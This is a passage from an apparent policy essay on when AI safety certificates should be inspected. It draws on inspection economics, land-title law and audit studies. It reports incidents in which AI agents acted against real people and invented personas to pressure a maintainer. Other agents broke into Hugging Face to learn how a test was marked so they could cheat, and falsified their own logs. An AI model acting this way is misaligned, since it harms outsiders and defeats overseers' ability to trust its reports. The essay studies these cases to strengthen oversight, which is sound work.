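Some experimental evidence supports a value of about 0.5. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or a secret political loyalty, and then trained them not to admit it. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong. When the agent could only use ordinary conversation, its guesses included the right answer 35.5% of the time. With the three best additional tools, the figure was between 51.6% and 58.0%.

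Across that range, the hospital's p* falls only from 4.2% to 2.6%. But results varied widely around the average. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. A stronger investigator would probably do better on both. This investigator knew there was something to find, though, which a hospital's inspector doesn't.

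Sometimes *q* is close to zero. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated audits while varying how much of the model the auditor could see, how many questions it could ask, and how large a program it could use to analyse the answers. In one experiment, the developer of a small classifier sometimes deceived the auditor by returning the model's answer to a different input. An auditor that saw only the final answers did no better than guessing, however many questions it asked. If *q* were 0.01, the hospital's p* would be 150%, so that inspection would not be justified however bad the certificate was.

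Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors for large language models and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. A buyer worried about an unfamiliar fault therefore has reason to discount a detector's published success rate, although these scores aren't values of *q*.

The same work is useful to a buyer whose vendor refuses to show the inside of the model. On average, a lie detector with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's hidden layers, where intermediate calculations take place, scored 0.90. One with access to a single hidden layer needed only 100 transcripts to score 0.92. More data can make up for some of the missing access. Access to the inside added little when measuring whether a classifier treats two groups differently, because the answers already contained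 the information. The hospital should identify the fault it fears before choosing what to pay for.

### How far back to search

Inspection can be partial, so a user of a certificate has to decide how much of the evidence to read. Land buyers face the same decision under the ordinary American system of recorded deeds, where they choose how many decades of old documents to search. Each further decade back costs more to search than the last, because old records deteriorate. Baker, Miceli and colleagues (2002), in *Optimal Title Search*, modelled the search as a series of steps and found that reading the entire record is generally not worth the cost, so the best search leaves some doubt about who owns the land. They also found that the limits American states place on the required length of a search varied from state to state as the model predicted.

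The hospital should judge each stage of an inspection separately. Suppose that reading the certifier's test logs costs $10,000 and finds 30% of faults, and that repeating the tests costs another $50,000 and finds a further 20%. Together they make up the $60,000 inspection in the table. If *p* is 4%, the full inspection is worth its cost under the rule. But the second stage costs $50,000 and saves only 0.04 × 0.2 × $4 million, or $32,000. The hospital should therefore read only the logs, unless they make the certificate look less reliable.

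A cheap stage of inspection can be worthwhile even if it finds very little. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI agent that checks the tasks in a benchmark, a standard set of tests, for about $0.60 each. Auditing a 500-task benchmark costs $200 to $400. The audit checks the benchmark rather than the product, so it might prevent only one loss in fifty. Even so, at $400, the hospital's p* for the audit would be 0.5%.

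*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that an AI checker may fail in the same ways as the AI system it checks, so the amount of checking appears to rise while the errors that matter still get through. If the certifier used one model to mark the tests and the hospital uses a closely related model to check the marking, *q* may be much lower than the checker's general accuracy suggests.

### Sharing an inspection

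The break-even value is 40% for the single small firm and 1% for the forty firms, even though they all have the same chatbot and the same certificate. The inspection costs $20,000 whether one firm reads the report or forty do. If the forty firms share it, each pays $500 to protect $100,000. If they each inspected separately, they would spend $800,000 in total to learn much the same thing.

A certificate is itself a kind of shared inspection, which the vendor usually pays for. When buyers organise a second one, they choose the inspector and the questions. Buyers probably set up their chatbots differently from one another, so their shared inspection covers only what the setups have in common. If it found 30% of the faults that matter instead of half, p* would be about 1.7%, still far below 40%.

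The harder part is getting forty firms to pay. If the inspection finds a fault and the vendor fixes it for everybody, a firm that contributed nothing also benefits, so each firm would prefer that the other 39 pay. *The Economics of Land Title Reform* (Miceli and Kieyah, 2003) describes a similar obstacle in land reform. It argues that voluntary adoption of a better title system is unlikely to succeed, even when it would make nobody worse off, because each landowner doesn't capture all the benefits of joining.

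A trade association or an insurer that covers all forty firms could collect the money. The insurer wouldn't need to persuade anyone, because it has the whole $4 million at stake, which makes its p* 1%.

European financial regulation already provides for shared inspections of important technology suppliers. In 2017 the European Banking Authority accepted that banks using the same cloud provider could audit it jointly, to reduce the burden on the banks and the provider, according to *EBA encourages banks to pool their resources for cloud audits*, a note by the law firm RPC. Under the current rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024), a financial firm may use "pooled audits" and, where appropriate, third-party certificates for computing services that support critical or important functions. But it "shall not over time rely solely on" certificates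 or on audit reports that the supplier provides. It must check that they cover the systems it cares about and are up to date, and it must keep a contractual right to audit the supplier, alone or with others. The regulation is not specifically about AI, but its approach of letting firms rely on certificates most of the time while keeping the right to inspect would suit AI certificates well.

### Losses that fall on somebody else

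The $4 million covers only the hospital's own loss. Suppose a faulty triage assistant would also cause $12 million of harm to patients, who would never be compensated for it. Counting everyone's losses, p* is 0.75%. If *p* is 2%, inspection is worth its cost overall, but the hospital still saves money by not inspecting, and patients bear the added risk.

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) makes the same point about buyers judging the quality of work. They inspect only when their own benefit is at least the cost, so they sensibly skip checks that would be worthwhile for society. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* applies the point to companies that deploy AI agents. Each company chooses how much to spend on verification but bears only a fraction of the social cost when something goes wrong. In the model, spending on verification falls towards zero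 as that fraction does.

A limit on what the company can pay has the same effect. If the developer of the billion-dollar model has only $100 million to lose, its p* for the $10 million inspection is 20%, while the public's is 2%. For any *p* in between, a regulator would want the inspection but the developer wouldn't pay for it. A legal presumption like the one in Ohio's HB 628 would widen this gap.

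Land buyers tend to err in the other direction. Arruñada and Garoupa (2004), in *The Choice of Titling System in Land*, model an owner who can pay to make a title safer. The owner pays if doing so reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. If recording a deed costs $500 and cuts the expected loss from 3% to 1% of the land's value (again, invented figures), recording is worthwhile for any parcel valued above $25,000. This is the inspection rule solved for the value at stake instead of the probability.

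But when an owner loses land to somebody with a better claim, the claimant gains it. Society as a whole loses only the cost of the dispute and the trouble it causes for later sales. Owners ignore the claimant's gain, so they usually buy more protection than is socially useful. Arruñada and Garoupa see this as a reason to price or tax title services above cost. In contrast, when an AI triage assistant sends a patient with a heart attack to the back of the queue, nobody gains what the patient loses. A buyer of AI that ignores harm to outsiders therefore inspects too little.

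### How indemnity changes who looks

If the certifier promised the hospital a further $3 million of indemnity, the uncovered loss would fall to $1 million and p* would rise from 3% to 12%. Full indemnity would leave the hospital no financial reason to inspect the evidence. That may be acceptable to the hospital, but indemnity doesn't make the triage assistant any safer.

When someone promises to cover a loss, the reason to inspect passes to them. Title insurance in the United States is an example. *The Economics of Land Transfer and Title Insurance* (Miceli and Sirmans, 1995) explains that courts there generally award disputed land to the earlier owner with a legitimate claim, so current owners often buy insurance against losing it. *Title Insurance* (Arruñada, 2004) describes how American insurers took over the examination of titles because the public records were so poorly organised. Insurers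 keep whatever they don't pay out, so they have a motive to screen titles, fix defects and avoid bad risks.

Title insurers pay out only about 5% of their premiums in claims, compared with 50% to 80% for other insurance, according to the Complex Systems podcast episode *The $4,000 insurance policy designed to never pay out*. The episode treats title insurance as badly overpriced, and it may well be. But title insurers also spend money finding defects before they issue a policy, which would explain some of the difference.

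An AI insurer will have the same motive only if it expects to pay claims. It also needs access to the evidence and the freedom to refuse cover or charge more for a product that looks bad. It won't take into account a patient whose injury the policy doesn't cover.

### What happens if everybody relies

So far *p* has been fixed, but it depends partly on how many people inspect the evidence. In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors on public transport collected only about half their own cost in fines. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses the complaint to introduce a model in which passengers decide whether to buy a ticket and the operator decides how often to check.

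If the operator checked everybody, everybody would pay and the inspectors would collect no fines, but if it hardly checked at all, many passengers would stop paying. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the share of fare dodgers equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. With a fine of €60 and a cost of 60 cents per check, 1% of passengers would dodge the fare. If fewer did, checks would lose money and the operator would cut them back, while if more did, extra checks would make money.

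The cost of a check corresponds to *C*, and the fine corresponds to *q* × (*L* − *R*), the value of an inspection to a buyer when the certificate is bad. Dividing the first by the second gives p*, the buyers' break-even value. So if certifiers cut corners whenever they can get away with it, the share of certificates that are wrong and cause losses should drift towards p*. In a market of small firms that each rely on certificates separately, that share could rise to 40% before any of them had a reason to inspect. If the same firms shared inspections, they would have a reason once it passed 1%.

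This is a model, and nobody has measured such a drift in AI certificates. Real certifiers have reputations and professional standards, and some would do careful work even if nobody checked. But a laboratory's certificates may be reliable only because some buyers inspect the evidence, so a low error rate doesn't show that inspection is unnecessary. Each inspection also makes the certifier more careful with the next certificate, a benefit that the buyer who inspects doesn't count.

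Munich's ticket inspectors did worse than the model predicts, and Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers had learned to recognise them. Similarly, a certifier that could predict which files its customers would open could take care over those and neglect the rest. Random spot checks would make the files harder to predict.

### Where the rule fails

The rule works least well for rare disasters. Suppose a certifier puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of a catastrophe if the certifier's argument is sound. Writing *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for a sound argument, the chance that matters is

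P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

In their example, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The total risk is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

This can reverse a decision. Suppose a model could cause $100 billion of harm, and an inspection costs $10 million and has an even chance of finding the fault. Then p* is one in 5,000. If the certified chance of disaster is one in a million, the regulator should apparently rely on the certificate. But if the argument has a one in 100 chance of being flawed, and a flaw would make the chance of disaster one in ten, *p* is about one in 1,000 and the regulator should inspect. Both inputs are guesses, though one in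 100 isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite studies suggesting that hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though they are trying hard to get them right.

For such risks, checking the certifier's arithmetic is less useful than finding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first, because both would then have to fail. An obvious objection is that tiny probabilities of enormous harm could justify almost any precaution. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. The precaution is also limited, since the regulator in this example is considering a $10 million inspection, not a ban.

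A risk that nobody has thought of is worse. Estimates of *p* and *L* leave it out, and inspectors aren't looking for it, so *q* is close to zero. A low *q* raises p*, so the formula favours relying on the certificate when people know least about the risk. It is a mistake to treat relying and inspecting as the only choices. A hospital that can't find out enough about a triage assistant can also use it on fewer patients, keep a nurse in charge of the decision, or not buy it.

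The rule also relies on averages, which are of little use to a buyer that a single loss would ruin. A hospital chain that buys hundreds of products can expect its good and bad luck to partly balance out. For a small firm that a $100,000 loss would close, *L* should include the value of the business, which lowers its p*. A hospital that assigns a dollar value to a patient's death in order to apply the rule is also making a moral choice.

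When harm is irreversible, inspection also needs to happen before the harm can occur. A firm whose chatbot gives customers the wrong opening hours can find the fault next month and apologise, but if a triage assistant might kill a patient in its first week, inspecting it in the second is too late. For such harms, a legislature may reasonably name events that require the evidence behind a certificate to be inspected, whether or not the calculation favours inspection.

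## When a certificate must be opened, and how to open it

Land law has long had to decide when a buyer should have looked behind the certificate. The leading answer comes from *Assets Co v Mere Roihi*, a group of New Zealand appeals that the Privy Council (1905) decided together. A buyer keeps the land even if asking more questions would have revealed a fraud, but may lose it if they suspected something and asked no questions "for fear of learning the truth".

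### *Assets Co v Mere Roihi*

In the 1870s Robert Cooper bought three blocks of Māori land on the east coast of New Zealand's North Island. Such sales had to go through the Native Land Court, whose judges were supposed to check that the deal was fair and that the buyer had paid. For one block, the judge couldn't complete the papers because he had no certified plan of the land. Another judge completed them about ten years later and backdated them. By then Cooper's interests had passed through a trading firm and a failed Scottish bank to the Assets Company of Edinburgh, which took its papers to the registry and became the registered owner.

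Some of the Māori owners sued to get the land back. They argued that the company had obtained its registration by fraud and that the Native Land Court's orders were void. The New Zealand Court of Appeal found for them, but the Privy Council reversed. It said that fraud meant actual dishonesty by the registered owner or its agents, and that the company's agents had honestly believed their papers were good. It also said that the registrar had been right not to ask how the papers came about. The judges thought that if officials had to examine the procedure behind every order people brought them, "their action would be paralysed".

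The registrar relied on a warrant from the Governor, which rested on an order of the Native Land Court, and the company relied on all of them. Nobody after the court had a duty to check its work, which was poor. Gilling (2004) argues in *Vexatious and an Abuse of the Process of the Court* that the law achieved certainty by sacrificing the interests of the Māori owners. The rule was based on the assumption that frauds were rare and isolated. But irregular purchases of Māori land were common in the nineteenth century, so the rule harmed a whole class of people and took away their main way of getting land back.

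The owners also lost money. In 1903 the company had offered £20,000 to settle, but it needed legislation to do so, and the Cabinet refused to get involved. After the Privy Council's decision the owners had neither the land nor the £20,000, and they owed about £5,000 in costs. The Mangatu Incorporation, which administered a different block some distance away and had only some of the same owners, eventually spent £10,492 on the litigation.

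Gilling's criticism seems right, and it applies to AI certificates too. A rule that excuses people for not checking the evidence is only as fair as the examination they relied on. If a certifier works as badly as the Native Land Court did, many of its certificates will be wrong, and patients won't be any safer because their hospital relied on one in good faith when it bought a system.

The Privy Council's exception for people who avoid the truth is fairly narrow. Skead and Carruthers, in *Fraud against the Registrar*, quote an Australian judge who described such wilful blindness as "a form of designed or calculated ignorance". A hospital manager who files ChestReader's certificate unread because she is in a hurry has only been careless. But if radiologists report that ChestReader keeps missing tumours, and she tells them not to write to the vendor because the answer might be awkward, her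 conduct is much closer to what the Privy Council had in mind.

### What Australian lenders have to check

A test that depends on suspicion protects people who take care never to become suspicious. The Australian states of New South Wales, Victoria and Queensland have dealt with this for mortgages by judging lenders on what they did rather than what they suspected. A lender must take reasonable steps to verify the borrower's identity. If it doesn't, and the mortgage turns out to be forged, a Queensland lender doesn't get the benefit of indefeasible title, and in the other two states the registrar may cancel the mortgage.

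Under the newer rule, the Radomskis' honesty would not have been enough to protect the mortgage that Mr Frazer's wife forged. They would also have had to show that somebody took reasonable steps to check who was signing for him.

The check takes little effort, and the lender does it, who is dealing with the borrower anyway. Anyone who relies on an AI certificate could have similar duties. Before a hospital gets any legal protection from ChestReader's certificate, it could have to confirm that the certificate is current, that the version number matches, and that the certificate covers the patients the hospital plans to use ChestReader on. This takes perhaps an hour. It won't reveal a badly designed test, but it would reveal that a hospital had bought version 5 with a certificate for version 4.

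Australian courts have also ruled against lenders who misled the registry. In *Australian Guarantee Corporation v De Jager* (1984), somebody forged Mrs De Jager's signature on a mortgage of her home. The lender didn't know about the forgery, but one of its employees knew that the witness hadn't seen her sign, and the company lodged the document anyway. The court treated this as fraud, and the lender lost its protection against her. Skead and Carruthers dislike the label "fraud against the Registrar" for such cases because the owner bore the loss. Likewise, an AI vendor that gives a certifier a false statement harms the patients more than it harms the certifier.

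### Seven events that should open an AI certificate

We can use the same approach to decide when someone must open a certificate, whatever the cost under the inspection rule. An outsider could usually verify the events in this table without having to work out what anyone suspected.

| Event | Example | What to open first |
|---|---|---|
| Material change | The vendor replaces the model inside ChestReader | The tests that the change could affect, which need repeating |
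| Use outside the scope | The hospital starts using ChestReader on children | Any evidence about children |
| Serious incident | ChestReader's error injures a patient, or a doctor catches a dangerous error just in time | The records of that case and the tests most like it |
| Contradictory evidence | Staff find far more missed tumours than the certificate implies | The test images and how the certifier marked the answers |
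| Misstatement to the certifier | The vendor left out a fault that it knew about | Everything the certifier accepted on the vendor's word |
| Conflict of interest | The lead tester turns out to own shares in the vendor | A sample of the tests, which somebody else should repeat |
| Lapse | The certificate expires, or a condition in it fails | A list of what has changed since the tests |

None of these events shows that the certificate is wrong. A tester with shares in the vendor may have done excellent work, but the hospital has lost its reason for taking that work on trust. (Ohio's HB 628 uses some of the same events, though only as grounds on which an injured person can attack the presumption.)

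"Material change" needs the most careful definition. It means a change to the system, its safeguards or its use that could alter the certified conclusion, and vendors and certifiers will disagree about which changes could do that. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that would require audits of large AI developers, has a similar problem. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature, that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. This is circular, because the definition is supposed to determine when a new assessment is necessary. The bill leaves a federal official to write proper criteria within 180 days. A certificate can do better by listing the components that the vendor may not change without telling the certifier, as Annex A did in the ChestReader example.

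The hospital and the vendor should agree on how many failures justify opening the certificate before anybody sees the results, or people will argue about every mistake. Suppose the certificate puts ChestReader's failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and the hospital carefully reviews 1,000 of its own images. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the hospital would find two or more failures about 26% of the time, four or more about 2% of the time, and five or more less than half a percent of the time. Two failures are therefore not enough to justify opening the certificate, but five are, because chance would rarely produce so many.

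The threshold also depends on how many hospitals are counting failures. If 50 hospitals each review 1,000 images and report at four failures, there is about a 60% chance that at least one will report by luck alone. It would help if they all sent their counts to the certifier, which could add them up and open the certificate once for everybody. That would take much less work than 50 inspections.

Different people will notice different events. The vendor knows about a new model, the hospital knows about the children's ward, and the certifier ought to know who owns shares in what. Each of them should therefore be required to tell the others.

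### A test case: Mythos 5 in July 2026

The cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted against real people is a useful case for checking the list. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of one challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. When Mythos 5 tried to plant its malicious code, it also invented several people to pressure the software's maintainer. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

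Suppose that in early July a certifier had signed a certificate stating that a security product built on Mythos 5 doesn't act against outsiders.

Several of the events would not have applied. Nobody had changed the model, the certificate was only a few weeks old, and perhaps nobody had lied to the certifier. It isn't clear that this was a serious incident either, since nobody came to harm. The FRONTIER Act uses the term "critical safety incident", which covers theft of a model, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control, and a model's deception of its own developer outside a test designed to provoke it. Only "loss of control" comes close, and the bill's definitions don't explain it. AISI thought that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse result, which is a good argument for counting near misses as incidents, as aviation does.

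Contradictory evidence is the event that clearly applies. A model that does this in one run out of five, under any realistic conditions, casts doubt on a claim that it doesn't do it. The vendor would reply that the conditions weren't realistic. AISI had deliberately left the internet open and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and it points out that the public doesn't get the models in that form. Some of the instructions were also faulty and led the agent to think that it could not solve the task within the rules. (In other runs it had what it needed and misbehaved anyway.)

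This reply may be right, but it is a reason to open the certificate. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, for defensive security work, and without the safety filters built into Fable 5, a related model that is more widely available. Invited customers' use may therefore be closer to the test conditions than the general public's. An inspector could compare the customers' set-up with the test's in a few days. The likely result is a narrower certificate, perhaps one that excludes unmonitored use with open internet access.

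The incident also raises the question of whether the tests behind other people's certificates were monitored. The unsanctioned behaviour began on July 25, but AISI didn't notice it until July 28, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Once alerted, AISI shut everything down in about an hour, but it had no monitoring designed for the test itself. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers the lack of monitoring the common failure in this and several similar incidents, according to Scientific American. AISI has since searched about 40,000 transcripts of its earlier tests for behaviour it might have missed.

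Anthropic has described four incidents in which its models reached the open internet during tests, although the testers had told the models they had no access. The same outside partner had built all four tests, and a configuration mistake caused the incidents. When a test is faulty, somebody has to open every certificate that used it, including those of products that have never caused trouble.

### The certifier's duty to act on warning signs

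So far, the duty to look has mostly fallen on buyers and vendors. *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in February 2017, concerns the certifier. In 2008 Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse. In 2010 the French authorities found that the company had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone, and she had hers removed in 2012.

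TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had assessed the manufacturer's quality system. It visited the factory eight times, always by appointment, and never examined the implants or the business records. Schmitt sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the manufacturer wasn't buying enough approved silicone.

The Court held that a certifier in TÜV's position had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or read the company's business records. But once the certifier had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to do its job properly. Schmitt lost in the German courts a few months later because there was no proof that TÜV had received such evidence.

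This resembles the rule in *Assets Co* and has the same side effect. A certifier that never reads invoices will never see a suspicious one, so it will rarely have a duty to investigate. The EU has partly fixed this for medical devices by requiring surprise visits at least once every five years. For AI, the list of events would also help, because a certifier that receives a hospital's report of five missed tumours can't say it had no warning.

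The FRONTIER Act would give certifiers of the most powerful models a more explicit duty. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, an IVO would have to send a supplemental report within seven days of determining that

- its earlier finding of acceptable risk is no longer valid,
- the corrections it recommended would no longer be enough, or
- something the developer told the government in response to an earlier report is no longer accurate, or is materially misleading.

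The report would go to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The developer would have seven days to describe what it will do, and the IVO another seven to give an opinion on whether that is adequate. The Under Secretary would have to receive both the developer's response and the IVO's opinion within 21 days of the developer's receiving the report. The process could take four weeks from the IVO's determination. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict or suspend the model.

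The seven-day deadline runs only from the day the IVO makes its decision. An IVO that received a worrying report in March and thought about it until June would still be on time if it wrote within a week of deciding. A second deadline, running from the day the report arrives, would fix this.

The bill would let the Under Secretary order a new assessment at any time, without waiting for the IVO, to reproduce earlier findings, check whether the developer has made the recommended corrections, or respond to a significant change in risk. It names a critical safety incident and a substantial modification as examples of such changes.

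The access rules are also fairly strong. The developer would have to give the IVO unredacted records and access to its systems and staff. It could impose only confidentiality rules narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe in its report any material limit on what it saw. Both the developer and the IVO would have to keep the full report and its supporting material for at least five years and show them to the Under Secretary or the Attorney General on request.

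A hospital would get much less. It could read the public version, in which the developer has to explain what it has blacked out, but it would have no right to the rest. Government officials could ask the Under Secretary to review an excessive redaction, and the bill exempts material the Under Secretary holds from freedom-of-information requests. These limits are reasonable, since some of the material would help attackers, but a hospital with doubts would have to persuade an official to open the certificate on its behalf.

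### Opening a certificate, step by step

Whoever opens the certificate, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Preserve the records. The vendor keeps a working copy of the certified version, with its filters and instructions, and stops any automatic deletion of logs, incident reports and relevant emails. The certifier does the same with its test questions, results and notes. This has to come first, because a vendor that hurries to fix a fault may destroy the evidence of it.
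2. Name a cleared inspector. Both sides need to trust this person with secrets, and neither should be paying for a particular answer. The original certifier can explain its work but shouldn't be the only judge of it. The parties also settle in writing what the inspector may see and publish, and who decides if they disagree.
3. Read the unredacted report. The inspector compares it with the public version and looks for what the public version left out, such as failed attempts, access that the vendor refused, and doubts that the testers wrote down.
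4. Repeat a sample of the tests. The inspector chooses the sample, not the vendor, and adds some new tests aimed at whatever caused the opening.
5. Confirm, narrow or withdraw the certificate, and tell everybody who may be relying on it.

The sample in step 4 can be small. Suppose the certifier recorded 3,000 passes, but 5% of them were failures marked wrongly. If the inspector picks 60 at random and marks them correctly, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If only 1% were wrong, the inspector would need about 300 for the same chance. The inspector can use this sample to check whether the certifier did what it said, but not to establish how often ChestReader fails in use, which still takes as many new tests as before.

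Running the tests again, unlike marking the old answers again, can produce different answers, because many AI systems don't give the same answer every time. A single new failure may be chance, so the inspector should repeat that test several times before accusing anyone.

A confirmed certificate should carry a new date and an account of what the inspector checked. In the example of the 50 hospitals, a narrowed certificate might still cover ChestReader on four makes of scanner but not on the fifth, where it missed most of the tumours. Withdrawal is right when the inspector can't tell which evidence is still good, as may happen when the vendor has lied about several things. During an inspection of a product that could kill somebody, the safest course is for the hospital to treat the doubtful part of the certificate as suspended and have a radiologist check every result. The chatbot that gives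 opening hours can stay in use while it is inspected.

### What cryptographic attestation can prove

An inspector may spend a lot of time just establishing which model the certifier tested. Cryptographic attestation can settle this without anyone handing over the model. It combines digital fingerprints with a chip that contains a secret signing key.

The developer supplies the model, and the certifier supplies the test questions and the program that marks the answers. The chip loads all three into a sealed area of its memory, which even the owner of the computer isn't supposed to be able to read or change, and calculates their fingerprints. It runs the test. Then it signs a statement of this form:

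signature over (fingerprint of the model, fingerprint of the questions, fingerprint of the marking program, results, random number)

The certifier chose the random number just before the test, so the developer can't pass off an old statement as a new one. Anyone can check the signature with a public key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. If someone later changes a single digit of the results, the check fails.

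If the chip is sound, a valid statement proves that this marking program produced these results from this model and these questions. It would expose a certifier that mixed up two versions, or a vendor that doctored its test logs. If the hospital's supplier runs the product on the same kind of chip, the hospital can also check that the model answering its requests has the fingerprint on the certificate. Unlike an ordinary fingerprint check, this works even when the model runs on somebody else's server.

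The chip's security can fail. Foreshadow, an attack published in 2018, extracted signing keys from Intel's secure chips and would have allowed an attacker to forge such statements. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't need a trusted chip. It shows mathematically that a computation was done correctly while keeping the model secret, but it takes far more computing than the test itself.

Neither technique can show that the questions were good. The model may have seen them in training, or it may be able to tell when it is being tested and behave differently on the ward. Unless the scheme also records every attempt, the developer may have run the test 14 times and shown the certifier only the best result. The proof also doesn't cover anything without a fingerprint, such as a filter or a hidden instruction. The Governor's warrant in *Assets Co* was also genuine, but the problem was in the proceedings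 that led to it.

### Six days at OpenAI

Very few people have carried out such a deep inspection and published what it involved. In July 2026, many OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for a total of six days.

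METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that the investigators used about $400,000 worth of credits for running OpenAI's models. OpenAI provided the credits free, and METR took no payment. The estimate leaves out the investigators' salaries and the time of the nine OpenAI researchers they interviewed in some depth.

They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the test would be marked, so that they could cheat. They also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained some false entries, though all the ones the investigators found were small experiments. (Attestation wouldn't have caught these, because a signature can show that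 nobody has changed a log since the signing but not that its entries were true when an agent wrote them.)

The investigators had planned to stay for two days. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They pointed out the limits of this selection, and OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They then expanded and revised their report considerably. An inspector who had accepted only the first sample would have had a less complete picture without knowing it.

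Even so, the investigators couldn't run the main model involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers had no access either. That was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just helped break into another company, but it meant nobody could reproduce the behaviour under controlled conditions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough investigation needs the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews and a way to search the training data. At OpenAI, METR had the interviews and most of the transcripts.

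The investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they sometimes didn't catch for a while, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. They couldn't rule out that it had deceived them. In the inspection rule, these problems lower *q*, the chance that an inspection finds the fault.

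METR's terms also gave OpenAI the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, apart from the redactions marked in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. But it admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected to the terms and wanted access and editorial independence like those of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. METR probably got about as much as it could for a voluntary investigation. But someone opening a safety certificate would need more, because the agreed questions left out whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, which is what such a certificate is about.

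If an inspection like this cost $400,000 and had an even chance of finding the fault, it would make sense for the hospital with $4 million at stake only if the certificate had more than a 20% chance of being wrong and causing that loss. For the model that could cause $1 billion of uncovered harm, the threshold is 0.08%. The real cost was higher, but inspecting the most dangerous models would make sense even if it were ten times as high.

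Examining the evidence earlier might have taken less work. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covers OpenAI's own report on the incident. Several researchers told METR that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. If a certificate had stated that these agents stayed within their limits, evidence against it would have existed well before July, but only inside the company. An outside certifier would have had to hear about it from the staff.

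### When staff talk to inspectors

On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

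The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that the company cited how he communicated with METR as the reason for firing him, without explaining further, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor and, according to the researchers' joint letter, was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also feared that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

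Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. Both sides could be partly right, since someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something that company policy forbids. But other employees will have noticed that a colleague lost his job in a dispute that involved contact with an evaluator. They may say less to the next inspector, even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate.

The FRONTIER Act's right of access to staff would be of little use if staff were afraid to answer. The written terms in step 2 should therefore cover conversations as well as documents. They could list what employees may discuss with the inspector, name someone outside the employee's chain of command to rule on doubtful cases within a day, and bar the company from punishing anyone who follows that ruling. This would also protect the company, because an employee who ignored the ruling and shared a secret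 would have no excuse.

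## Who pays when a relied-on certificate is wrong

Inspectors will miss some wrong certificates, and others will never give anyone a reason to check the evidence behind them. In land registration, a person harmed by such an error can usually claim compensation from an assurance fund. AI certificates have no such fund. Setting one up would be harder than it looks, because land funds stay solvent mainly by dealing with bad titles one at a time, and errors in AI certificates might not turn up that way.

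### How an assurance fund works

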